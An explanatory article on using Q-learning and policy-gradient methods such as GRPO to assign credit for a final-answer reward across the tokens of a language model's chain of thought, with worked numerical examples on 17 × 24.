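# Q-learning on chain-of-thought reasoning: passing a final-answer reward back to earlier tokens

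## A reasoning trace as a sequence of decisions

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The program stores an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow each action it can take in a given situation. Christopher Watkins devised the method in the 1980s for agents that explore a small world one step at a time. Researchers have since tried to apply it to large language models that reason in text.

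A reasoning model answers a maths question by first writing out its working, called its chain of thought, and then giving the answer. It writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. The working and answer together form a trace of T tokens. In the simplest kind of training, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a terminal reward R, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward does not show which lines of the working were sound. Q-learning can pass it back from the end of the trace towards the beginning, so that each token gets its own value.

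### States, actions and one late reward

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for what state comes next, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far (a "prefix"), and the action is the next token. The reward is 0 after every token except the last, and R after the last.

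Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model has written "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 +". The state is the prompt followed by that text. If the model now writes "68", the next state is the current state with "68" added to the end.

Appending a given token to a prefix always has the same result, unlike actions in most reinforcement learning problems, where a chess opponent may reply in different ways or a robot's wheels may slip. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of token. The prefixes also form a tree, in which each prefix has exactly one predecessor and a trace never returns to an earlier state. However, a program can go back to a stored prefix and have the model continue from it again, as often as the budget allows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that the model, its tokeniser and its sampling settings must stay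 fixed between these attempts.

The language model is the policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible next token a probability. After "340 +", it might give 0.7 to "68", 0.2 to the incorrect "58", and 0.1 to an opening bracket, after which it would write out 17 × 4 again.

### Putting a value on a prefix and on a token

The return from a given token onward is the sum of all rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every token of delay. Gamma lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a correct answer three tokens away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. As a trace has only one reward that can differ from zero, the return from token t reduces to

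G_t = γ^(T − t) · R.

Yang and colleagues report that work on language models commonly sets γ to 1, which is safe because every trace ends. The return from any token is then R. The definitions below use γ = 1 unless γ appears in them.

The state value V(s) is the expected terminal reward from prefix s onward. Since R is either 0 or 1, V(s) is the chance that the model, carrying on as it usually does, reaches the right answer. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the model has added token a. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. For the prefix ending in "340 +", some invented but consistent numbers look like this:

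| Next token | Probability | Action value Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.7 | 0.95 | +0.175 |
| 58 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.675 |
| ( | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.125 |

The state value is the probability-weighted average of the action values, 0.665 + 0.020 + 0.090 = 0.775. The wrong token still has a value of 0.10 because the model sometimes corrects the error later. The right token has a value below 1 because the model may still add 340 and 68 incorrectly. The advantages, weighted by the same probabilities, always sum to zero.

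These are values for a particular policy, written Q_π where the difference matters. Q-learning instead aims to estimate Q*, the value of an action if every later token is the best possible one. In a maths solution, the two can differ greatly. Even after "58", the model could still write "no, 17 × 4 is 68" and finish correctly, so Q* for that token is 1. With γ = 1 and deterministic transitions, Q* is 1 if any route to a correct answer remains within the length limit, and 0 otherwise. Q* alone therefore hardly distinguishes a good step from a recoverable mistake. A discount factor below 1 helps separate them by favouring shorter routes, and a penalty for straying from the original model does so by favouring routes that are more likely under that model.

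### The Bellman equation and the Q-learning rule

Write s′ for the prefix s with token a appended, and r for the reward on that step. The Bellman optimality equation is

Q*(s, a) = r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all possible next tokens a′. After the last token there is no next prefix, so the second term vanishes and Q* equals R. In general the right-hand side also contains an average over the states that might follow, but for text only one can. A sister equation holds for the values of a fixed policy: the average over next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities, takes the place of the maximum.

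The idea behind the equation, which Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality, predates its use in learning by decades. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) states that whatever the first decisions are, the remaining ones must form an optimal policy for the state that results. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) studied the corresponding recurrence, with its maximum over decisions. Its example is a factory machine that wears out. At each stage the operator can carry on producing, inspect a part or replace it, and the lowest expected cost of making N items follows from the lowest expected cost of making N − 1. This backward calculation requires the probability of every breakdown in advance.

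Watkins wanted to do without that knowledge. In *Turing Award 2025*, a page of reminiscences, he recalls finding a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus in the library of Philips Research Labs, where he worked, and wondering what a small animal living inside such a process could learn if it saw only one state at a time. His answer, in the doctoral thesis he submitted in 1989, was to turn the equation into an update rule:

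Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target in brackets. Suppose the current estimate for the opening bracket after "340 +" is 0.40, and the best estimate at the next prefix is 0.90. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the new estimate is 0.65. This kind of update, which sets the value of one prefix from the value of the next, is called a Bellman backup.

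Peter Dayan pointed out that Watkins's proof sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two then wrote a full proof. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) shows that the estimates converge to Q* if rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each state-action pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The result also holds for γ = 1 if the process is certain to end.

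But the theorem assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action, and Watkins and Dayan warn that the method may fail to converge with other representations. A language model cannot use such a table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prefixes and training will visit almost none of them. A neural network has to estimate the values instead, generalising from one prefix to another, and the theorem does not guarantee that these estimates will converge.

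The rule is slow on long traces because each backup carries value back only one step. Watkins illustrates his page with a half-trained run on a 500 by 500 grid, where value spreads outward from the target in what he calls "slow back-chaining". The rule also tends to overestimate values, because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose a hundred possible next tokens all have a true value of 0.5, and their estimates have independent random errors of about 0.1. The largest estimate will typically be near 0.75, and the backup passes that excess to the previous token. Double Q-learning, a common remedy, keeps two sets of estimates, picks the best token with one and reads its value from the other.

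### Learning from estimates or from results

Bootstrapping means setting one estimate from another. A simpler alternative is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the final results of complete traces. To value the prefix ending in "340 +", the model can finish the solution 100 times. If 78 of the answers are correct, the estimate is 0.78, with a standard error of about 0.04. This estimate is right on average because it doesn't depend on any other estimate. But it takes a lot of compute, since the 100 completions give the value of only one prefix, and a single completion can give only an estimate of 0 or 1.

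Bootstrapping needs no new completions and can update a prefix's value from the next step, but any error in the next step's estimate carries over. If the estimate after "68" is too high, the estimate for "340 +" will be too high as well. The learned model that supplies these estimates is called a critic. It takes a prefix and predicts its value, such as 0.78 for the prefix above. A critic can learn from complete results, bootstrapped targets or a mixture, so using one still leaves a choice between the two kinds of estimate.

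On-policy learning uses only traces from the current model, such as the 16 attempts it has just made at 17 × 24. Off-policy learning can also use traces from other sources, such as last week's attempts by an earlier version of the model or a teacher's worked solution. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the estimated value of the best next token, even if the trace contains a different one.

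That freedom has a drawback when the agent sometimes acts at random. In a standard textbook example, an agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, so the agent keeps falling off. Sarsa, a related on-policy method that backs up the value of the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer, safer path. A language model also picks its tokens partly at random, so Q* can favour a short mental calculation that the model usually gets wrong when it samples.

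### Which tokens earned the reward

Credit assignment means working out how much each token or step contributed to the final result. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described it in 1961 as a basic problem for any program that learns from success and failure in a complex task. He said that if a win at chess rests on a million decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are largely independent of one another.

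Minsky used Friedberg's program-writing system as a cautionary example. It generated 64-instruction programs at random and, after each success, made every instruction in the successful program more likely to recur. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which used what is now called bootstrapping, did much better. At every move, it compared its evaluation of a position with the value it got by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference as an error signal without waiting for the game to end.

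The advantage defines a token's credit as the expected reward with that token minus the expected reward with a token drawn from the policy at the same prefix. Zhang points out that a different reference token, or a different rule for continuing the trace, defines a different quantity. In the example, the slip "58" has an advantage of −0.675 if the model's own policy continues the trace, and zero if every later token is the best possible. Two correct methods can therefore assign different credit to the same token.

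Reasoning models have made the old problem much larger. According to Zhang, a trace runs to about 500 tokens on easy problems at the level of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 10,000 to more than 30,000 on hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, an American high-school competition. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information. On a typical AIME trace, training has to use that bit to assign credit across about 23,000 decisions, most of which are routine and a few of which may have settled the outcome.

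Most current training uses policy gradients instead of computing Q-values. Policy gradients adjust the model directly so that tokens from successful traces become more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely. The two common forms are PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses a critic to estimate an advantage for each token, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several traces for the same problem and gives every token in a trace the same advantage.

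GRPO gives every token in a trace equal credit, which is close to the scheme Minsky doubted, and tokens in a proof or calculation depend heavily on one another. Zhang still considers this a crude approximation that works for shorter traces. Yang and colleagues found that published research is concentrated on critic-free policy gradients and Monte Carlo credit, while value-based methods and bootstrapping are largely unexplored. They present this gap as a possible research topic but do not argue that every such gap needs filling.

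## Q-learning worked by hand on a short solution

Suppose the model solves 17 × 24 in four decisions: it splits the problem into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, writes 340 for the first product, writes 68 for the second, and answers 408. A real tokeniser would break the first decision into several tokens, but the calculation is easier to follow if each decision counts as one token. The trace then has length T = 4, and the model receives the terminal reward of 1 after writing "408".

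The Q-table has one entry for each pair of prefix and next token, all starting at 0. Each update changes only the entry for the token just visited, as in the standard "asynchronous" algorithm that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. With γ = 1, the target for "408" is the reward, and the target for any earlier token is the highest entry at the next prefix. A pass is one run of updates through all four tokens.

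### One token per pass

With a learning rate of α = 1, each update replaces the old entry with its target. The first pass runs from the first token to the last. The target for the split is the best entry at the next prefix, which is still 0, so the split's entry stays at 0. The same happens to the entries for "340" and "68". The last update sets the entry for "408" to 1. On the second pass, that 1 becomes the target for "68", so the reward moves back one token.

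| After pass | Split | 340 | 68 | 408 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A trace of T tokens needs T passes, so DeepSeek-R1's average AIME trace would need about 23,000. The delay comes from the order of the updates, because each target uses an entry that the current pass has not yet updated. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn et al., 2025) describes the same slowdown for language models and adds that values from a neural network behave similarly.

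A lower learning rate delays the reward further. With α = 0.5, each update moves an entry only halfway to its target:

| After pass | Split | 340 | 68 | 408 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| 12 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The reward still reaches the split on the fourth pass, but only a sixteenth of it arrives. The entry there reaches 0.5 after seven passes and exceeds 0.9 after twelve. After n passes, the entry k places from the end equals the chance of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a fair coin, because both quantities satisfy the same recurrence. In a trace of T tokens, the first token's entry therefore reaches 0.5 after 2T − 1 passes, or about 46,000 passes for 23,000 tokens.

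A low learning rate is useful when the same action can have different results, because it averages over them. Adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, so α = 1 does no harm in a table of Q* values.

The table converges even though nothing discounts the reward. Standard proofs rely on a γ below 1 to shrink the errors at each update. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) shows that a proof can use the expected time to the end instead. The paper studies tasks in which an agent tries to reach a target state, which is equivalent to a terminal reward of 1 or 0 with γ = 1. In the four-token example, its error measure divides each entry's error by the number of tokens left and takes the largest result. In the α = 1 table, this measure falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and finally 0. The theorem guarantees that one exact update of the whole table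 multiplies the measure by at most 1 − 1/T, which is 0.75 here but 0.99996 for 23,000 tokens.

### Updating from the end, or several steps at once

Reversing the order of the updates removes the delay. If the pass starts with "408", its entry becomes 1. The target for "68" is then 1, and so, in turn, are the targets for "340" and the split. With α = 1, a single backward pass fills the whole row, however long the trace is.

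*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) gives a similar example, a corridor of four states with a reward of 1 at the far end. The agent turns back once on the way, so its route has five steps. Five backward updates are enough to learn the best path. If steps are instead picked at random from the same route, it takes more than 40 updates to make learning the best path almost certain.

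With a learning rate of α = 0.5, one backward pass gives the four tokens values of 0.063, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The reward reaches the split in that single pass, but each step halves it. Lee and colleagues set α to 1 within each backward pass to avoid this decay. At α = 0.5, reversing the order means the split needs exactly three fewer passes, and in general the first token needs T − 1 fewer.

Chang and Bansal compared the two orders on nine benchmark problems. They set α to 1 on the first visit to an entry, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. In the arithmetic example, this schedule would leave the split at 1/24 after four forward passes, even lower than with a constant α of 0.5. In their deepest benchmark, the target is at least 76 steps from the start. Forward updates still had an error of 1.0, the largest possible, after 280 million sampled steps, although every attempt had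 reached the target. Backward updates brought the error to 0 within 215 steps. The first backward pass benefits from α = 1 at every new entry, whereas in the forward order the first visit only copies a zero.

A different remedy is to look further ahead in each update. The n-step return adds up the next n rewards and only then uses an estimate from the table:

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n−1) + γ^n · max Q(s_(t+n), a).

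With n-step returns, a single reward directly affects the n preceding tokens, as Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) explain in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With n = 2 and α = 1, the first forward pass sets both "68" and "408" to 1, and the second sets the other two to 1. A trace of T tokens needs T/n passes, rounded up. With n = 4, one pass is enough, but every target is the final result of the trace, so the method no longer bootstraps and is instead a Monte Carlo estimate from a single sample.

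The two remedies differ when a later trace fails. Suppose every entry in the table is 1, and the model writes "58" instead of "68", answers 398 and gets a reward of 0. A backward pass with α = 1 sets "398" and "58" to 0 but leaves "340" at 1, because the best token after it is still "68". A four-step return also sets "340" and the split to 0, even though the error came after them, because it takes a maximum only at the end of its window, while the backward pass takes one at every step. Programs that use n-step returns on old traces usually correct for this by reweighting each trace by how likely the current policy is to write it, though Clavier and colleagues derive a multi-step loss that doesn't need these weights.

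### The value of a choice under the current policy

Now suppose the model sometimes gets the first decision wrong and writes 17 × 20 + 4, leaving out the second multiplication by 17. After the correct split, the current policy reaches the right answer 80% of the time. After the wrong split, it notices the omission 25% of the time, writes the correct split, and again has an 80% chance. Otherwise it answers 344 and fails. The policy's own value for the wrong split is therefore

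Q_π = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2.

The two action values differ by 0.6, and this gap is the credit for choosing the correct split over the wrong one. If training moves one percentage point of probability from the wrong split to the correct one, the model's success rate on this problem rises by 0.6 percentage points.

The two advantages stay 0.6 apart, but their values depend on how often the policy makes the mistake. If it picks each split half the time, the state value is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. If it picks the correct split 90% of the time, the state value is 0.74 and the advantages are +0.06 and −0.54. Once the policy usually picks the correct split, that choice gets little extra credit and the rare mistake gets a large penalty.

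*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) uses advantages to reward individual steps in mathematical reasoning, so a step can receive credit even if the trace later fails.

### Why Q* can be 1 on both branches

Q* is the reward under the best continuation, even if the policy rarely takes it. The wrong split therefore has a Q* of 1, because the model can still correct the omission and answer 408.

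| First decision | Q of the current policy | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 17 × 20 + 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0 |

The table of estimates may still separate the two splits early in training. If the first few traces with the wrong split all end in 344, the entry for that split stays at 0. But one in five such traces succeeds on average, and the first success sets the entry to 1 in a backward pass. Later failures cannot lower it, because the maximum still selects the successful continuation, so collecting more data removes the distinction between the splits.

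The model doesn't need to correct its working for Q* to be 1, because the maximum runs over the whole vocabulary and so includes a continuation that goes straight to "408". Even on a problem far beyond the model's ability, the opening of almost any attempt has a Q* of 1, because some string of tokens is the right answer. With γ = 1 and a hard maximum, these ties follow from the definitions, so even unlimited data and perfect estimates would not break them.

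Setlur and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. They measured the value of a step by having a second model, the "prover", finish the solution. A very capable prover could succeed from good and bad steps alike, so its advantages were close to zero. In the fork example, if the prover makes K attempts from each split and succeeds when any of them is right, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q_π)^K. The difference between the two splits is 0.6 with K = 1, 0.41 with K = 4, and only 0.03 with K = 16. As K grows, the chance of success approaches Q*. Setlur and colleagues found that moderately strong provers worked best, and that some provers weaker than the model in training could also help it.

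Models recover from bad steps often enough for it to matter in practice. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) examined logical proofs by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Many of the correct proofs contained a misleading step from which the model recovered.

Q* can still be used to choose tokens. Chang and Bansal prove that always taking an action with the highest Q* gives the best chance of success, provided the episode must eventually end. A length limit on the trace meets that condition. But since most tokens tie on Q*, a model following this rule could write tokens that make no progress until just before the limit, and only then write the answer.

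Near the token limit, the Q* values are no longer tied. Clavier and colleagues note that the state includes time information, since the length of a prefix shows how many tokens remain. If one token remains, "408" has a Q* of 1 and every other token has a Q* of 0. If the required answer format takes six tokens and six remain, a token that begins another check of the working drops to 0, while the token that begins the correct answer stays at 1. In a trace of thousands of tokens, this exception applies only to the last few.

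### Why a table fails on real traces

The table for 17 × 24 was useful because several traces passed through the same prefixes. Long reasoning traces soon diverge. In a test reported in *The Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 40 traces for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500. All 40 traces began with the same 32 tokens on 125 problems, the same 128 tokens on only 5, and the same 256 tokens on none. This measure is strict, because a single different trace breaks the match. But *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) compared failed traces on AIME 2025 directly with other attempts in the same group, and found that they shared a median of only 58 tokens.

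After that point, almost every prefix occurs only once. A backward pass with α = 1 then copies the terminal reward into every remaining entry, so all the tokens of a correct trace get 1 and all those of a failed one get 0. These tokens get equal credit within a trace because the table contains nothing to compare them with.

Some training methods do use the few prefixes that traces share. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) arranges six answers to each question in a tree and values each prefix by the average reward of the answers that begin with it. This average estimates Q for the current policy instead of Q*, and it changes only where answers branch. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark to 87.0%, compared with 82.4% for GRPO. The answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the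 extra signal largely disappeared when the tree had very few branches.

*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about speech. The method discards any prefix that appears in only one answer, since it gives no estimate that other answers can use. The paper also proves that the amount of sharing never increases further into the answers, so a method that looks only for shared prefixes tends to select the opening boilerplate.

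Deeper in a trace, the values have to come from a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) faced the same difficulty with video games, where they treated each sequence of screens and moves as a separate state. They called separate estimates for every sequence "totally impractical" and trained a network to predict the values from recent screens, reducing the squared difference between each prediction and its Bellman target. For a maths solution, such a network could learn from one trace that leaving out a multiplication usually leads to failure, and give a low value to the same omission in a new trace.

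Replacing the table with a network also makes the faster method, updating from the end, less reliable. In a table, setting "68" to 1 changes no other entry, but in a network it also shifts the values of similar prefixes. Neighbouring prefixes are very similar, so an overestimate near the end can grow as it passes back through repeated maximums. The Atari program avoided long runs of related updates by drawing past steps at random, which is the slow order in the corridor example. Lee and colleagues kept the backward order but mixed each new value with the network's existing estimate. Across 49 Atari games, their method matched the standard network's average score with 5% of the game frames.

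## The same credit for every token: GRPO

Most developers of reasoning models avoid valuing prefixes, usually by using GRPO, which gives every token in a trace the same credit. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 as a simpler form of PPO that needs no critic and uses fewer computing resources. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely adopted for both reasoning models and agents. A method based on Q-values has to outperform GRPO by enough to justify its added complexity.

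### A group of four traces

For each problem, the model writes a group of G traces and a program gives each trace a reward. The advantage of trace i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24:

| Trace | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
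| A: correct split, 340 + 68, answers 408 | 1 | +1 |
| B: leaves out the second "17 ×", answers 344 | 0 | −1 |
| C: correct split, 340 + 58, answers 398 | 0 | −1 |
| D: leaves out the second "17 ×", notices, answers 408 | 1 | +1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct trace gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. If only trace A had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so trace A would get +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the group would have no effect on the model.

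Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. GRPO keeps two safeguards from PPO. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, and clipping stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction, ε, since the model wrote the trace. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.50 to 0.60, but a rare token's can rise only from 0.010 to 0.012. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that clipping can hold back unusual, exploratory tokens and make the model's attempts too alike. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a much looser ε of 10 for the first stage of the model's reinforcement learning.

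In the group above, the choice of split gets no net credit, even though the correct split raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%. The correct split appears in traces A and C and the wrong one in B and D, and the advantages cancel within each pair. The difference in credit appears only over many traces. If the model picks each split half the time and the groups are large, the correct split gets +1 in 80% of its traces and −1 in 20%, which averages to +0.6, while the wrong split averages −0.6.

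### Why equal credit is right on average

GRPO's equal credit follows from the mathematics of policy gradients. The probability of a trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise a quantity fastest. For the success rate it is

∇(success rate) = average over traces of R · [∇ log π(a_1 | s_1) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)].

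The terminal reward R multiplies the whole sum, so every token in a trace gets the same weight. Averaged over enough traces, the update is the same as if each token were weighted by its exact advantage.

Subtracting a baseline from R can greatly reduce the noise in the update without changing its average, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the trace in question. Gong and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, the best baseline is the expected reward for the prompt, which PPO estimates with a critic and GRPO with the group's mean reward. GRPO's mean includes the trace's own reward, which multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G without changing its direction. This factor is 3/4 for a group of four and 15/16 for a group of sixteen.

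Dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the average direction of the update on any single problem with rewards of 0 and 1, but it changes how much each problem counts. At a success rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the update. At 1%, it is about 0.1, so the update grows tenfold. GRPO therefore puts more weight on very hard and very easy problems than a plain average of success rates would.

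### How many traces reveal the effect of one token

Suppose one token moves the chance of success from 40% to 60%. With n traces from each branch, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.4 × 0.6/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n), or √(0.48/n). The true gap of 0.2 equals two standard errors when n = 48. Smaller effects need far more traces:

| Chance of success without and with the token | Traces needed per branch |
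|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 48 |
| 45% and 55% | 198 |
| 49% and 51% | about 5,000 |
| 49.5% and 50.5% | about 20,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time.

To train R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek sampled 16 traces each time a question came up. Training went through the questions 1.6 times, so a typical question came up once or twice and produced 16 or 32 traces, most of which soon diverged. That many traces is too few to measure even a large effect of one token on one problem. But the full run of 10,400 steps, with 512 traces each, produced about 5.3 million traces. Habits such as checking a multiplication recur in many of them, and training a neural network can combine evidence about a habit from different problems.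 The method doesn't need to measure the effect of any particular token, provided that its errors average out.

The split between problems and attempts affects the noise too. For B problems with G traces each, Gong and colleagues write the mean squared error of the update as

c_1/B + c_2/(B·G) + c_3/(B·G·(G − 1)).

Here c_1 measures how much the ideal update differs between problems, and c_2 and c_3 measure the variation between traces for the same problem. If the total number of traces is fixed, larger groups give a better baseline but cover fewer problems. The best size is G = 1 + √(c_3/c_1), which is 16 if c_3 is 225 times c_1. Gong and colleagues found that the best size changes between datasets and during training, and that adapting it produced better models than keeping it fixed.

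A group contributes nothing to training if all its answers are correct, because every advantage is then zero. With a success rate of 90%, this happens in about 19% of groups of sixteen, and at 99% it happens in 85%. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points out that learning stalls when the traces in a group are too similar.

### Correct steps punished, idle steps rewarded

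Trace D shows how GRPO credits individual steps. Because each token leads to exactly one next prefix, the exact advantage of a step is just the change in state value from before it to after it:

| Step in trace D | Value before | Value after | Exact advantage | GRPO credit before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the second "17 ×" | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Notices the omission and corrects the split | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
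| Finishes correctly | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The exact advantages add up to +0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. GRPO gives that sum to every step, so it rewards the omission along with the correction. In trace C, the model splits the problem correctly (exact advantage +0.3) and then miscalculates 17 × 4 (−0.8). GRPO gives both steps −0.5. A sentence that restates the problem has an exact advantage of zero, but GRPO gives it +0.5 in a successful trace and −0.5 in a failed one.

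These errors cancel over many traces, but more slowly when the traces are longer. The squares of the exact advantages in a trace add up, on average, to the variance of the reward, which is at most 0.25. A longer trace divides this total among more tokens, so the typical advantage in a trace of T tokens is at most 0.5/√T, or about 0.022 for 500 tokens and 0.0033 for 23,000. Since the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, a typical token in the longer trace needs 46 times as many. A few decisive tokens may have much larger advantages, but the thousands of others still add noise to every update.

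Agents, which alternate between writing text and using tools, have even longer traces. Zhang cites a software-engineering test in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes one wrong tool call in its third turn and then fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as that call.

A common version of GRPO, described in *A Brief Overview* (2026), also divides each trace's contribution by its length. If a 1,000-token trace and a 10,000-token trace both fail with an advantage of −1, the longer trace gets a tenth of the penalty per token. Training therefore discourages long failures less, and the average update no longer exactly follows the gradient of the success rate.

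### The case for leaving values out

Despite this noise, GRPO has produced very capable models. R1-Zero started from a base model that had skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model also learned to write longer traces, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had labelled its intermediate steps. After further training stages, the finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH500.

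DeepSeek leaves out the critic partly because a critic is usually about as large as the model it helps to train. It also argues that predicting the final reward from a partial solution is particularly hard on long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also trained its Kimi k1.5 model without a critic, or value network. The team made this choice partly for efficiency. It also hypothesized that the usual way of assigning credit with value functions "may not be suitable for our context". Its method closely resembles GRPO, but it does not divide by the standard deviation after subtracting the group's mean reward. *Kimi K1.5* (2025) reports scores of 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH500.

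To explain this, the team imagines a partial solution with two possible next steps, one leading straight to the answer and the other containing errors. A perfect value function would give the flawed step a negative advantage, so training would discourage it. But the team considers exploring that step "extremely valuable for training the model to generate long CoT" (chains of thought). If the model recovers and answers correctly, a reward for the whole trace can teach it the pattern of trial and error. The team says it cares more about solving new problems at test time than about high accuracy on the training problems.

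This argument shows why recovered mistakes are useful, but it doesn't give GRPO an advantage over an exact critic. In the multiplication example, 80% of the traces with the wrong split fail, so GRPO also discourages that split on average. An exact critic would give the correction in trace D +0.6, slightly more than GRPO's +0.5, and would still penalise the omission, so it could teach recovery without rewarding the error. DeepSeek raises a stronger objection, that a real critic may be far from exact.

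### How much harder it is to learn from outcomes

Theory offers some support for training on final results alone. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process supervision, where each step of a trace has its own reward, with outcome supervision, where only the total reward is known. Its method fits a model of the step rewards so that their sums match the known totals as closely as possible.

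They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in the estimated performance of any policy is at most a constant times

T^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N),

where N is the number of traces and M the number of candidate reward models. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so. Outcome supervision therefore needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as traces get longer. The bound is still steep, since doubling T while keeping C fixed requires eight times as many traces for the same guarantee.

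The result is surprising because a reward model could greatly overestimate the reward for one half of a trace, greatly underestimate it for the other, and still predict the correct total. The proof rules this out for states that many traces pass through. Traces enter and leave such a state by different routes, and the errors before it cannot cancel the errors after it for every combination of routes.

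The theorem assumes that the traces are independent samples from one fixed policy, that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right, and that C is not too large. The last condition is a serious problem for text, because prefixes form a tree and two different token sequences never lead to the same prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, C essentially becomes the ratio between the probabilities of whole traces. If a new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, that ratio is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. For 23,000 tokens it is about 10^99, which makes the bound useless.

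The theorem's step rewards also differ from judgements of whether each step is sound. When the only reward is for the final answer, every step reward is zero except the last, which is R, and the two kinds of data are identical. Jia and colleagues use advantages to give intermediate steps useful rewards. They prove that replacing the original rewards with the exact advantages of any policy doesn't change which policy is best. Q-values don't have this property, because adding them up counts the same expected reward again at every step.

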